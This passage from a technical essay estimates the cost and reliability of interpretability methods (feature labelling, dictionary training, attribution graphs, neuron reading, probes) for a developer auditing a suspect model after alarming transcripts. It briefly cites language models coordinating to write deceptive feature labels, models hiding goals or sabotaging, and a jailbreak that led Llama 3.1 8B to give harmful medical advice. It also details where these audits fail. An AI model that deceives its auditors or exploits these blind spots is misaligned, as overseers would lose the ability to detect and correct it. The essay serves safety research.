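Anthropic's researchers mislabelled features even in arithmetic, where they could check the answers exactly. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums each feature fired on. They had made numerous mistakes when labelling the same features from ordinary text. For example, one feature fired when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Because the text that followed contained a number ending in 5, they took it for a feature that fires on any sum ending in 5, including 7 + 8.

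Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling apart features for rough sizes at different scales, and wondered how much worse this must be for "dozens of gradations of refusal features". An investigator studying honesty has no grid of 10,000 prompts with known answers. A feature for the model lying and a feature for text that describes a lie could easily get the same label, since both might fire on similar passages. Still, Ameisen and colleagues found that imperfect labels were good enough to reveal a lot of structure in their graphs.

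Some features are hard to interpret from the passages where they fire, because their role is to change what the model writes next. EleutherAI describes one that fires on an unrelated mix of function words and punctuation. The labelling model could not explain it until it was given the tokens the feature promotes, which were "her", "she", "herself" and other female pronouns. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* found that features with low fuzzing scores were, on average, slightly easier to explain by their effects on the model's output. Finding the promoted tokens takes one matrix multiplication, so a labeller should always have them.

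Features that depend on long stretches of text are harder to label. A labeller that sees 32 tokens can't recognize a feature that tracks something the user said 5,000 tokens earlier, and that pipeline left such features for future work. A developer that distrusts a model because of its behavior during a long task would need to give the labeller much longer passages, which raises the cost in proportion.

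Using language models to both write and grade labels creates another problem, which Kim and colleagues call a self-referential loop. They cite work showing that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive feature labels. A developer's best available labeller may be the model under investigation, or a close relative with similar training. An older model or another company's would be safer, even if its labels were somewhat worse.

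Agents that run experiments can improve the labels. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built one called *SAGE*, which proposes several explanations for a feature, writes text to test each one, and revises them according to whether the feature fires. Its explanations were significantly more accurate than those of earlier methods. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar system for Gemma 2 2B, in which one agent finds features and another tests explanations of them. Each feature takes many model calls, so these agents are better suited to a shortlist of features than to a whole dictionary.

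Kim and colleagues instead return to human review. Their system compares labels from three different language models, on the theory that labels are more reliable when independent labellers agree. A person inspects a small set of features and sorts them by what went wrong, such as a label that misses the context or a feature that fires with no coherent pattern. A simple classifier then uses those judgements to sort the rest. Three experts used the system on a dictionary of 16,384 features, about 1/1,800 of the 30 million considered here.

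### A second run finds other features

Even a perfectly labelled feature might not appear in another training run. When Yeung changed the random seed for his GPT-2 dictionaries, fewer than a quarter of the features reappeared, and Paulo and Belrose found a similar instability in a larger model. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same text in the same order, with different random starting values, and matched each feature in one with a counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart, where 1 means the same direction. They found that 30% of 131,000 features were shared for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% of 32,768 features were shared for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model.

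Training more dictionaries only slowly reduces the share of features that appear in just one. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other run. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would remain unmatched after eight more runs (0.58⁸). Dictionaries therefore seem to have a core of features that appear in nearly every run and a large fringe that appear in almost no others, so a developer can't complete its inventory of features by training two or three more dictionaries.

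Some features found in only one dictionary capture real patterns. One feature in the Pythia dictionary fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865. Its closest counterpart in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. The rarest features were the least likely to appear in other runs, so an investigator looking for something unusual could miss it in a single run.

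Some of the apparent loss comes from strict matching. Yeung changed one in every million stored activation values by the smallest possible step and retrained with the same seed. After retraining, 70.5% of features had a close match and 89.8% had a match under a looser standard, so most of the features that seemed lost had shifted only a little.

Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increases the overlap between runs and larger dictionaries reduce it. Both findings are a problem for a developer short of time, which will want the largest dictionary it can get as quickly as possible. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, improved the consistency of dictionaries by 17.6% over the average of six existing designs. Their method drops the encoder and searches for the best combination of features for each activation separately. That takes many rounds of arithmetic where an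 ordinary SAE needs one, so a frontier developer probably wouldn't have time to use it.

### Features at the wrong size

Dictionaries also divide single concepts into many narrow features, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that fired on all of them, but every feature covered only some of the prompts. Features became narrower as the dictionary grew. Some splits are arbitrary. Kim and colleagues show two features that both fire on tokens starting with "sta". Testing one label at a time doesn't detect splitting, because each feature looks sensible by itself.

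In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, so the general feature no longer activates on them. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words starting with L that may stay off for "lion" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. An investigator who relies on the general feature to detect every case will miss these, and its label does not show that they are missing.

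These problems limit what a developer can conclude from a hurried inventory. If the developer finds 40 features with labels about deception, that count depends on the dictionary's size and seed. If it finds none, the model may still represent deception across features with labels such as "sales pitches" and "alibis in crime fiction". A feature that the developer does find is more useful, because an intervention test can show whether its direction affects the model's behaviour, even if another run would not have produced that feature.

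Ameisen and colleagues handle feature splitting by grouping related features by hand for each graph. They describe this work as labour-intensive, but no automatic method they tried could make all the groupings they needed.

### Searching only for what matters

Most of the 30 million features are irrelevant to any particular concern. Ameisen and colleagues found that 2,931 features were prominent on two-digit addition in their 18-layer model, whose largest dictionary had 10 million features. At a minute each, one person could look at all 2,931 in 49 hours.

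A developer could apply the same idea to its alarming transcripts by running each one through the dictionary alongside a similar transcript in which the model behaved well, and keeping the features that are active in only one of the two. A 20,000-token transcript with 235 active features per token gives 4.7 million activations, but many of these are the same features firing repeatedly, and the team can make a shortlist by ranking features by the size of the difference. Spending five minutes on each of the top 3,000 would take 250 hours, or about three days for ten people. Comparing in both directions also finds features that should have been active but weren't, such as Haiku's "can't answer" features.

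Researchers can make another shortlist by comparing the suspect model with its predecessor. If the developer adapted the old dictionary by continuing its training, each feature has a counterpart in the old dictionary, and researchers can look for the features whose direction or firing rate changed most. A crosscoder, a dictionary trained on several sets of activations at once, allows a more direct comparison. If it is trained on both models together, each feature has one vector in the old model and one in the new, and a feature whose vector in the old model is close to zero may be something that training added. McDougall and colleagues describe this use of crosscoders, though the ones they released compare layers within a single model. They list detecting the traces of further training and checking models for hidden goals among the open problems their tools might help with.

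Comparing a new model with its predecessor misses any flaw that the predecessor already had and nobody noticed. It can also miss a change in how the new model uses an old concept. For example, a feature for "the user can't see this" might look identical in both models even though only the new one acts on it.

Two transcripts that differ in honesty usually also differ in topic, length and wording, so most of the features shortlisted by comparing them may reflect those other differences. The team can reduce this problem by using many closely matched pairs, but writing them requires some idea of what triggers the behaviour. If the behaviour appeared once in a long run and nobody can reproduce it, there may be no good pair to compare.

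Searching the labels for words such as "deception" or "sabotage" is quicker but misses more. The labeller wrote the labels from ordinary text, so the search mostly finds features for fraud reports, spy novels and arguments about honesty. A feature that fires when the model itself is misleading someone may have a label that doesn't mention deception, or may be missing from the dictionary even if another training run of the dictionary would have found it.

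## Reading attribution graphs and testing what they show

To find out what the model did with the suspicious features on a shortlist, researchers build an attribution graph for one output token, read it and test it on the real model. They have to repeat all of this for each new token they want to explain.

### Building a graph

Ameisen and colleagues first run the model on the prompt and record its activations, then build a simplified version of the model for that run. They freeze attention, so that each token keeps drawing on the same earlier tokens in the same proportions, and also freeze the factors by which each layer rescales the residual stream. They replace every MLP with the CLT's active features and add error nodes so that the output exactly matches the real model's.

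One feature now affects another only through multiplication by fixed numbers. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

Here a(s) is how strongly the source is active, and w(s → t) is the sum over every route from the directions s writes to the direction t reads. A route can go directly through the residual stream or pass through frozen attention from one token to another. The edges into a feature add up to the score that determines whether it fires.

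One backward pass from a target through the simplified model gives all the edges into that target. The program therefore needs one pass for each active feature, plus a few for the most likely output tokens.

The next step scores each node by its total influence on the output, including the influence it has through other nodes. The program drops the signs of the edges and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of shares, the influence along paths of every length is

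B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from a "say DAG" feature and 30% directly from a "Digital" feature, and "say DAG" gets half of its own input from "Digital". The influence of "Digital" on the output is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Finally, the program prunes the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. It keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence, then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

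### Why long prompts cost more

Every token in the prompt adds active features, and each feature's backward pass covers all the tokens before it. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles both the number of passes and the length of each one, so the compute roughly quadruples.

For a model like Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters, a backward pass takes at most about 64 billion operations per token. If the CLT has 235 active features per token, as Haiku's does, a 30-token prompt has about 7,000 active features, and the full graph takes about 14 seconds on one H100 at 50% of peak speed. At the same rate, a 10,000-token prompt has 2.35 million active features, and the full graph takes about 420 H100-hours.

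For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build only part of the graph. Their program starts from the output and repeatedly expands the most influential node it has found so far, until it has expanded a set number. With a limit of 7,500 nodes, the graph for a 10,000-token prompt takes about 2.7 H100-hours, but it covers only 0.3% of the active features, and the program counts the influence of the rest as error.

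Published timings are longer than this arithmetic suggests. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 20 minutes on one H100 for a simple question about an image, using a Gemma 3 model and a limit of 7,500 features. The arithmetic gives about four minutes even for the largest Gemma 3 model and a 300-token prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports averages of 23 and 46 minutes per graph for two image-generation models on an Nvidia A100, an older chip. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which used graphs to judge whether generated code was correct, skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters.

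Computing the graphs would still be practical for a laboratory. Even if its software ran ten times slower than the arithmetic implies, 1,000 graphs of 10,000-token prompts would take 27 hours on 1,000 chips, but reading them would take much longer.

### Reading the acronym graph

To read the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", a reader opens it in an interactive viewer and works through the most influential features, looking up the passages where each one fires and the tokens it promotes. Features in the early and late layers are easy to label, because most early ones respond to a particular word and most late ones promote a particular token. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so the reader may also have to look at what they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally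 found human ones more reliable.

The reader then groups the features. Three features fire on "Digital", each for a different capitalization or context. Those differences could matter on another prompt, but here it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. The reader therefore treats them as one group, called a supernode.

Once the reader has grouped the other features in the same way, the three paths from the words to "DAG" form a short diagram, with the paths from "Digital" and "Analytics" meeting at a "say DA_" group. Two more groups represent being inside an acronym and the N already in the prompt. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

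Deciding which features to group and which to leave out takes judgement, so two careful readers could draw different diagrams from the same graph. For a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, Ameisen and colleagues' "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name, because it plays the same part as the others on that prompt. They also leave necessary but uninteresting features out of their diagrams, such as those marking a sum as a maths problem.

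### Testing the graph

The error nodes guarantee that the simplified model's output matches the real model's, so the match is not evidence that the graph is correct. The graph is a hypothesis until someone tests it on the real model.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example where the two models may work differently. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders show a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features. These activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other. A CLT collapses all the "Copenhagen" features into the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but hides the loop. If the real model has the loop, the CLT graph misrepresents how it works.

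To test the acronym graph, researchers set every feature in a group to the opposite of its normal value and ran the real model again. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the group for its initial, as the graph predicted. The "say DA_" group weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics". Suppressing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output until they increased the suppression strength fivefold, partly because that group contains one feature while "say D_" contains six.

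These tests are easier to pass than they look because the researchers need to adjust the strength of the change. They also choose the range of layers to change, and for the acronym they used the range with the largest effect on the output. Because they freeze attention during the test as well, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed to match the graph. The informative part of the test is whether the effect carries on to later features and the output.

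Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reduced the first problem by fixing their labels and groups before they ran any tests. They give the most weight to changes in what the model writes. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" group and switched on the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because swapping the state features should not produce "Sacramento" if Haiku had simply memorized the sentence.

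Sums allow a more exact check. Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91.

They also tested the graphs for 20 prompts by switching off each feature and recording how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured change was 0.72, so a strong connection in a graph usually reflects a real effect in the model.

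Long chains of influence are less reliable. The researchers made the same change to the simplified model and to the real 18-layer model, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew with every layer. With larger dictionaries, the directions agreed slightly less and the sizes of the effects diverged much more. This gives an investigator working on a 61-layer model reason to trust a graph's individual steps more than an explanation that runs from the first layer to the last.

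Another way to check the method is to apply it to a computation researchers already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. The CLT had features that fire just before larger numbers, but its most influential feature promoted high years almost regardless of the starting year. For example, it would promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire suggests this may come from measuring one feature in isolation. The graph showed the right kind of feature but not the comparison with the starting year that makes the answer correct.

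### Hours per prompt

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic estimated that analyzing a short prompt takes a few hours. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, but tests can take more time. Their viewer also takes some time to learn, so staff borrowed from other teams are unlikely to work this fast in their first week.

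Two more recent papers give similar figures for fully annotating a graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives one to two researcher-hours, and *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) gives about two. Both cite Lindsey and colleagues for the number, so these aren't independent measurements.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this difficult to quantify. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The rate would probably be lower for transcripts that alarmed a developer, because the researchers chose their own prompts, and many were short and simple.

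### What a team can read in a month

Suppose a developer assigns 20 trained analysts to read graphs for 20 eight-hour working days, or 3,200 hours in total. At three hours a graph, they read about 1,070 graphs, of which about 270 are informative. If they also spend three hours testing each informative graph, they read about 850 graphs and test the 210 or so that are informative.

Each graph explains one output token. An agent that works on a task for a few hours can easily write 20,000 tokens, so 270 informative graphs would explain just over 1% of a single transcript. Reading a graph for every token would take 60,000 hours, or a month's work for 375 analysts, and three-quarters of the graphs would probably show nothing useful.

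The developer would only need to explain the tokens where the model committed to something, such as the name of a command it shouldn't have run, because most tokens finish a word or repeat a file name. With 50 such tokens per transcript, the team could cover about 21 transcripts in the month and get 12 or 13 informative graphs for each.

Choosing which tokens to trace is hard because the model may have settled on a plan thousands of tokens before it visibly acts. The graph for the final command may then show only that the model was following text it had already written, and the analysts have to build another graph for that earlier text. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which looks for written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer, traces selected tokens in the reasoning and produces one compact graph for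 each sentence. A developer could use the same approach to explain sentences instead of single tokens.

If the developer found nothing alarming during the month, it would have learned little. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method is quite likely to miss the computation that matters for safety, and that failing to find a problem should only very modestly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

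### Having software read the graphs

Anyone can now build attribution graphs for popular open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, published in May 2025, introduced a library and a free online viewer, and Draye and colleagues connected their CLT training code to that library. Researchers from five organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the method in a joint project led by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. This work has made it much easier to experiment with reading the graphs automatically, though nearly all the experiments use small models.

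Patel and colleagues tried the simplest approach, asking a language model to group features by their descriptions. GPT-5 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, described each feature in a Gemma 2 2B graph from five passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then grouped the 50 most influential features, sorted the rest into those groups in batches of 50, and merged or dropped groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 61 cents for one with about 585 nodes.

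They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had grouped by hand. A language model read the description of a group and had to pick out its one member from ten features. It succeeded 81% of the time for the automatic groups closest in size to the human ones, and 67% for the human groups. This may be partly because a language model most easily recognizes groups of features with similar meanings, while people sometimes group features by their role, as with the three "Digital" features.

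The software found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its strength made it more likely. On arithmetic, the software's labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew was there.

Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules to group features by how they respond to four or five variations of the prompt. One feature in the Dallas graph peaks on the word "is", which makes it look like a grammar feature. On the variations, it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so its function is to promote "capital". For the Dallas prompt, the rules sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The best available human grouping contained 21 features in five groups.

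They tested the groups by swapping one state for another, as in the Sacramento example but without freezing attention. For each of the 49 other states, they tried to change the answer to "Austin" by suppressing that state's features and amplifying those for Texas. The features to suppress always came from the rules, because nobody had labelled the other states' graphs by hand. The swap worked for 40 states when the Texas groups came from the rules, and for 38 when they came from human labels. It worked 6 times with the most influential features in the graph and never with random features.

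Swaps succeeded 73% of the time across all pairs of states, 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. In each case, the researchers searched for the strength and combination of groups that worked best. Swaps using random features, chosen with the same search, succeeded at most 8% of the time. The groups are therefore real, but a developer can't assume that a method tuned on one kind of question will work as well on another.

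In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process for graphs made of neurons instead of dictionary features. Their software records which input tokens made each neuron fire and which outputs the neuron promoted, then groups neurons with similar records. One language model writes a label for each group, and another uses the label to predict how the group behaves. On the capitals task, predictions from the automatic labels matched the real input patterns about as well as predictions from human labels, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. For the groups' effects on the output, the automatic labels did better, scoring 0.81 against 0.65 for the human labels.

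*ADAG* also comes closer to what an investigator would want to do. It found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safety training) that led Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice, and the researchers could change the behaviour by adjusting those groups. They still had to choose the number of groups by hand. They also started from a set of examples of the behaviour, so a developer with one alarming transcript would first have to reproduce the behaviour.

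At 61 cents a graph, labelling a graph for each of the 20,000 tokens in a transcript would cost about $12,000. With each graph limited to 7,500 nodes, 1,000 chips would need between two days at the ideal speed and three weeks at a tenth of that speed to build them all. No one would have time to look at 20,000 graphs, so software would have to choose which ones people see.

Patel and colleagues tried this on 1,000 graphs for short passages from Wikipedia. A second language model scored each graph for how interesting it was, and the researchers reviewed the ten highest-scoring graphs and found two worth presenting. In one, the model continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River". The model seems to have represented the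 river before naming it.

At that rate, 20,000 graphs would give analysts 200 to review and about 40 worth presenting. But the researchers didn't check the 990 graphs that the scorer rejected, so nobody knows how many interesting ones it missed. An unknown miss rate is acceptable when the goal is to find good examples, but a developer looking for signs of sabotage needs to know it. The developer could estimate it by planting known cases among the graphs and counting how many the scorer found. GPT-5 mini is also much weaker than the models a frontier developer has in late 2026, and a stronger model would probably miss fewer.

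### Smaller graphs and wider ones

Using fewer dictionaries also leaves less to read. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* used only four SAEs, placed about ten layers apart in the model's residual stream. Everything a later layer needs must pass through the stream, so each SAE captures what the model is carrying forward at that point. The paper searched for the smallest set of features that let the model keep doing a particular task, instead of tracing edges. One set of fewer than 20 features kept 95% of the model's performance.

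When the model had to predict the output of Python code that looks up a name in a list of names and ages, it relied on features that detect repeated words. If the name had appeared before, the model predicted a successful lookup. The researchers tested this with an example in which the name appeared in the wrong place, so the lookup should fail. The model gave the correct error message a probability of 8% and the first digit of an age 66%.

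Kimi K2 would need six SAEs, one every ten layers. By the earlier estimate of 2,300 H100-hours each, they would take 14 hours on 1,000 chips, compared with 15 days for the smaller CLT. However, the snapshots show which information the model needs but not how or when it computes it. The method also needs many prompts built from the same template, so it suits a behaviour that the developer can trigger at will better than one that appeared once.

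Adding attention nodes to attribution graphs makes them larger. In the graphs that Neuronpedia builds for Qwen3-1.7B, readers must interpret this new kind of node and label a second set of features. Nobody has published how long such a graph takes to read.

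## Tools that need little or no dictionary training

Dictionary training takes most of the machine time in the earlier estimates, and several newer tools avoid it. Neurons are already part of the model, so they can be studied on the first day of a pause. Probes and the Jacobian lens take minutes or hours to fit. Natural language autoencoders take longer, but they describe activations in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to label millions of features first.

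### The case for reading neurons

Most current models use a gated version of the MLP, in which each neuron computes

a = σ(g·x) · (u·x)

and adds a·w to the residual stream x. Here g, u and w are learned vectors, and σ is a smooth function that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs. Because u·x can be positive or negative, the neuron can push the stream along w or in the opposite direction. Researchers treat the two signs as separate "poles" and look for the job of each.

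Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that the poles mostly have recognizable functions, though he helped find the best-known evidence against this. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons for later neurons to recover. In 2026, he reported that no later neuron uses that combination. He now thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

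He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones. This suggests that superposition isn't simply a result of having too few neurons.

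Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization. For example, a language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata treats these shares as a rough guide because they depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes and what counts as one job. He reports similar results for models of up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but the detailed tests published in November used a much smaller model.

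Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran those tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each token to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They then traced what drove each neuron and what used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.

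Research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict when the neurons would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but this test is easy and also makes dictionary labels look better than they are. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, counting only damage that such a replacement could repair. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

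In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases the researchers sampled.

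Dictionaries also contain many of the model's neurons. In 13 open transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found many features whose input and output directions closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these features made up 58% of all feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model. A developer that trains transcoders for those layers therefore uses much of its compute to relearn neurons the model already has. Early layers contain far fewer such features, so dictionaries may add more there.

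### How neurons compare with trained tools

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using their descriptions, the passages where they fired most strongly and the tokens they promoted. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations.

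Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the two researchers or others had planted in the fine-tuned models. If a suspect model shares a base with its predecessor, its developer could start the same comparison on the first day, without adapting an old dictionary.

Results on other tests vary by task. Across eight models, neurons matched or beat transcoders at sorting text by a given concept. They did badly at detecting two-word phrases, but Shabalin and Piotrowski expect neurons in mixtures of experts to be more specific, because these models have so many neurons. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture of experts, neurons detected the right phrase 20.1% of the time. Attribution graphs made of neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs made with Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, but not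 lower than graphs made with some other transcoders.

Neurons need no training, but the developer still has to label them. Each gated neuron has three vectors, which total 21,504 parameters in a model as wide as Kimi K2. Nearly all of Kimi K2's trillion parameters are in its MLPs, so it has roughly 47 million neurons, or 93 million poles. That is three times the number of features in the 30-million-feature CLT. At the labelling speed estimated earlier, writing one label for each pole would take about 14,000 H100-hours, or 14 hours on 1,000 chips. Collecting passages from 10 billion tokens would add about 1,600 H100-hours at the speed of Goodfire's harvest. Agents that run experiments on each neuron would take much longer, so a developer would probably use them only for neurons that are active on the alarming transcripts.

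Other laboratories can reuse labels for open models. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) reported in November that the site had published 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations. A company investigating its own unreleased model has to write the labels itself.

### Whether neurons are enough

Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, accepts that many neurons have clearer meanings than people thought, but doubts that neurons are enough to explain a model. Models seem to perform more separate computations, such as looking up facts, than they have neurons, and if so, neurons with one meaning each can't perform them all. He also thinks the passages where a neuron fires most strongly can suggest a plausible but incomplete explanation of what the neuron does. He gives little weight to Cammarata's experiments that shrink a layer to ten neurons, because superposition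 works well only with many neurons.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, defends part of Cammarata's position. She expects superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for it, but thinks that superposition in the MLP neurons as well would create too much interference. Goodfire, using its method for splitting a model's parameters into components, also found fewer active MLP components than neurons, which is hard to reconcile with superposition in those neurons.

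Shone and Dunlap's experiments suggest how a model could know more facts than it has neurons. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A model could therefore store a fact as a combination of neurons that also help store other facts. This only partly answers the counting objection, because an investigator who can read each neuron involved may still have to work out what the combination does.

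The paper by Tigges and colleagues came out after Heimersheim wrote, and its finding that weak activations matter little partly addresses his concern about incomplete explanations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, in 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

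Goodfire's test also left one part of each MLP untouched, a shared expert that runs on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept in the same model rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12%. At most about 1.5 million neurons run on any one token in Kimi K2, so keeping 12% would mean up to 180,000 per token. That is too many to read, so neurons need the same kind of pruning as dictionary features. Arora and colleagues found that graphs of neurons can be as sparse as graphs of dictionary features, which suggests that pruning works, at least on the tasks they tried.

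Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look clear partly because of the router, which decides which experts process each token. A neuron looks selective if its expert only receives similar tokens. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet checked the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

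The tests of neurons also mostly use ordinary text. testingthewaters points out that people want interpretability because models can do new and unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, so results depend on which prompts researchers test. A neuron's rare second role might matter only on the transcript that caused concern. Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

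The 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right. A developer could have a correct label for nearly every neuron and still be unable to say how a model came to choose one action over another, just as a list of a company's employees and their jobs doesn't explain its decisions. The neuron results mainly shorten the preparation, and researchers still have to do the reading and testing.

### Probes

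A probe is a small classifier that answers one question about an activation, such as whether the text so far involves a harmful request. The usual form is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the activation, and w and b come from training on labelled examples. For a model as wide as Kimi K2, that is 7,169 numbers. If a team labels 10,000 passages of 1,000 tokens each, running them through the model takes 12 minutes on one eight-chip server at Goodfire's harvesting speed. Fitting the probe takes seconds or minutes more. Most of the time goes into collecting and checking the examples.

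Probes do well at the questions researchers train them to answer. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite earlier work in which SAEs did no better than simple classifiers like these on 113 tasks. A probe also takes little enough compute to run on every token the model produces, which is a big advantage when searching months of logs.

A probe can't find something nobody thought to look for. It also learns whatever separates the two sets of training examples, which may not be what the team intended. If a team trains a probe to detect lying, using transcripts where the model was instructed to lie, the probe may learn to detect the instructions instead. It would then miss a model that lies without being told to. The team can test for this with different kinds of examples, but genuine examples of a new model deceiving its developer are likely to be scarce.

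### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Anthropic's interpretability team introduced it in 2026. An older tool, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally scores tokens after the last layer. It works poorly at early layers because it leaves out the changes later layers would make.

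The J-lens approximates the effect of those later layers with one matrix per layer:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

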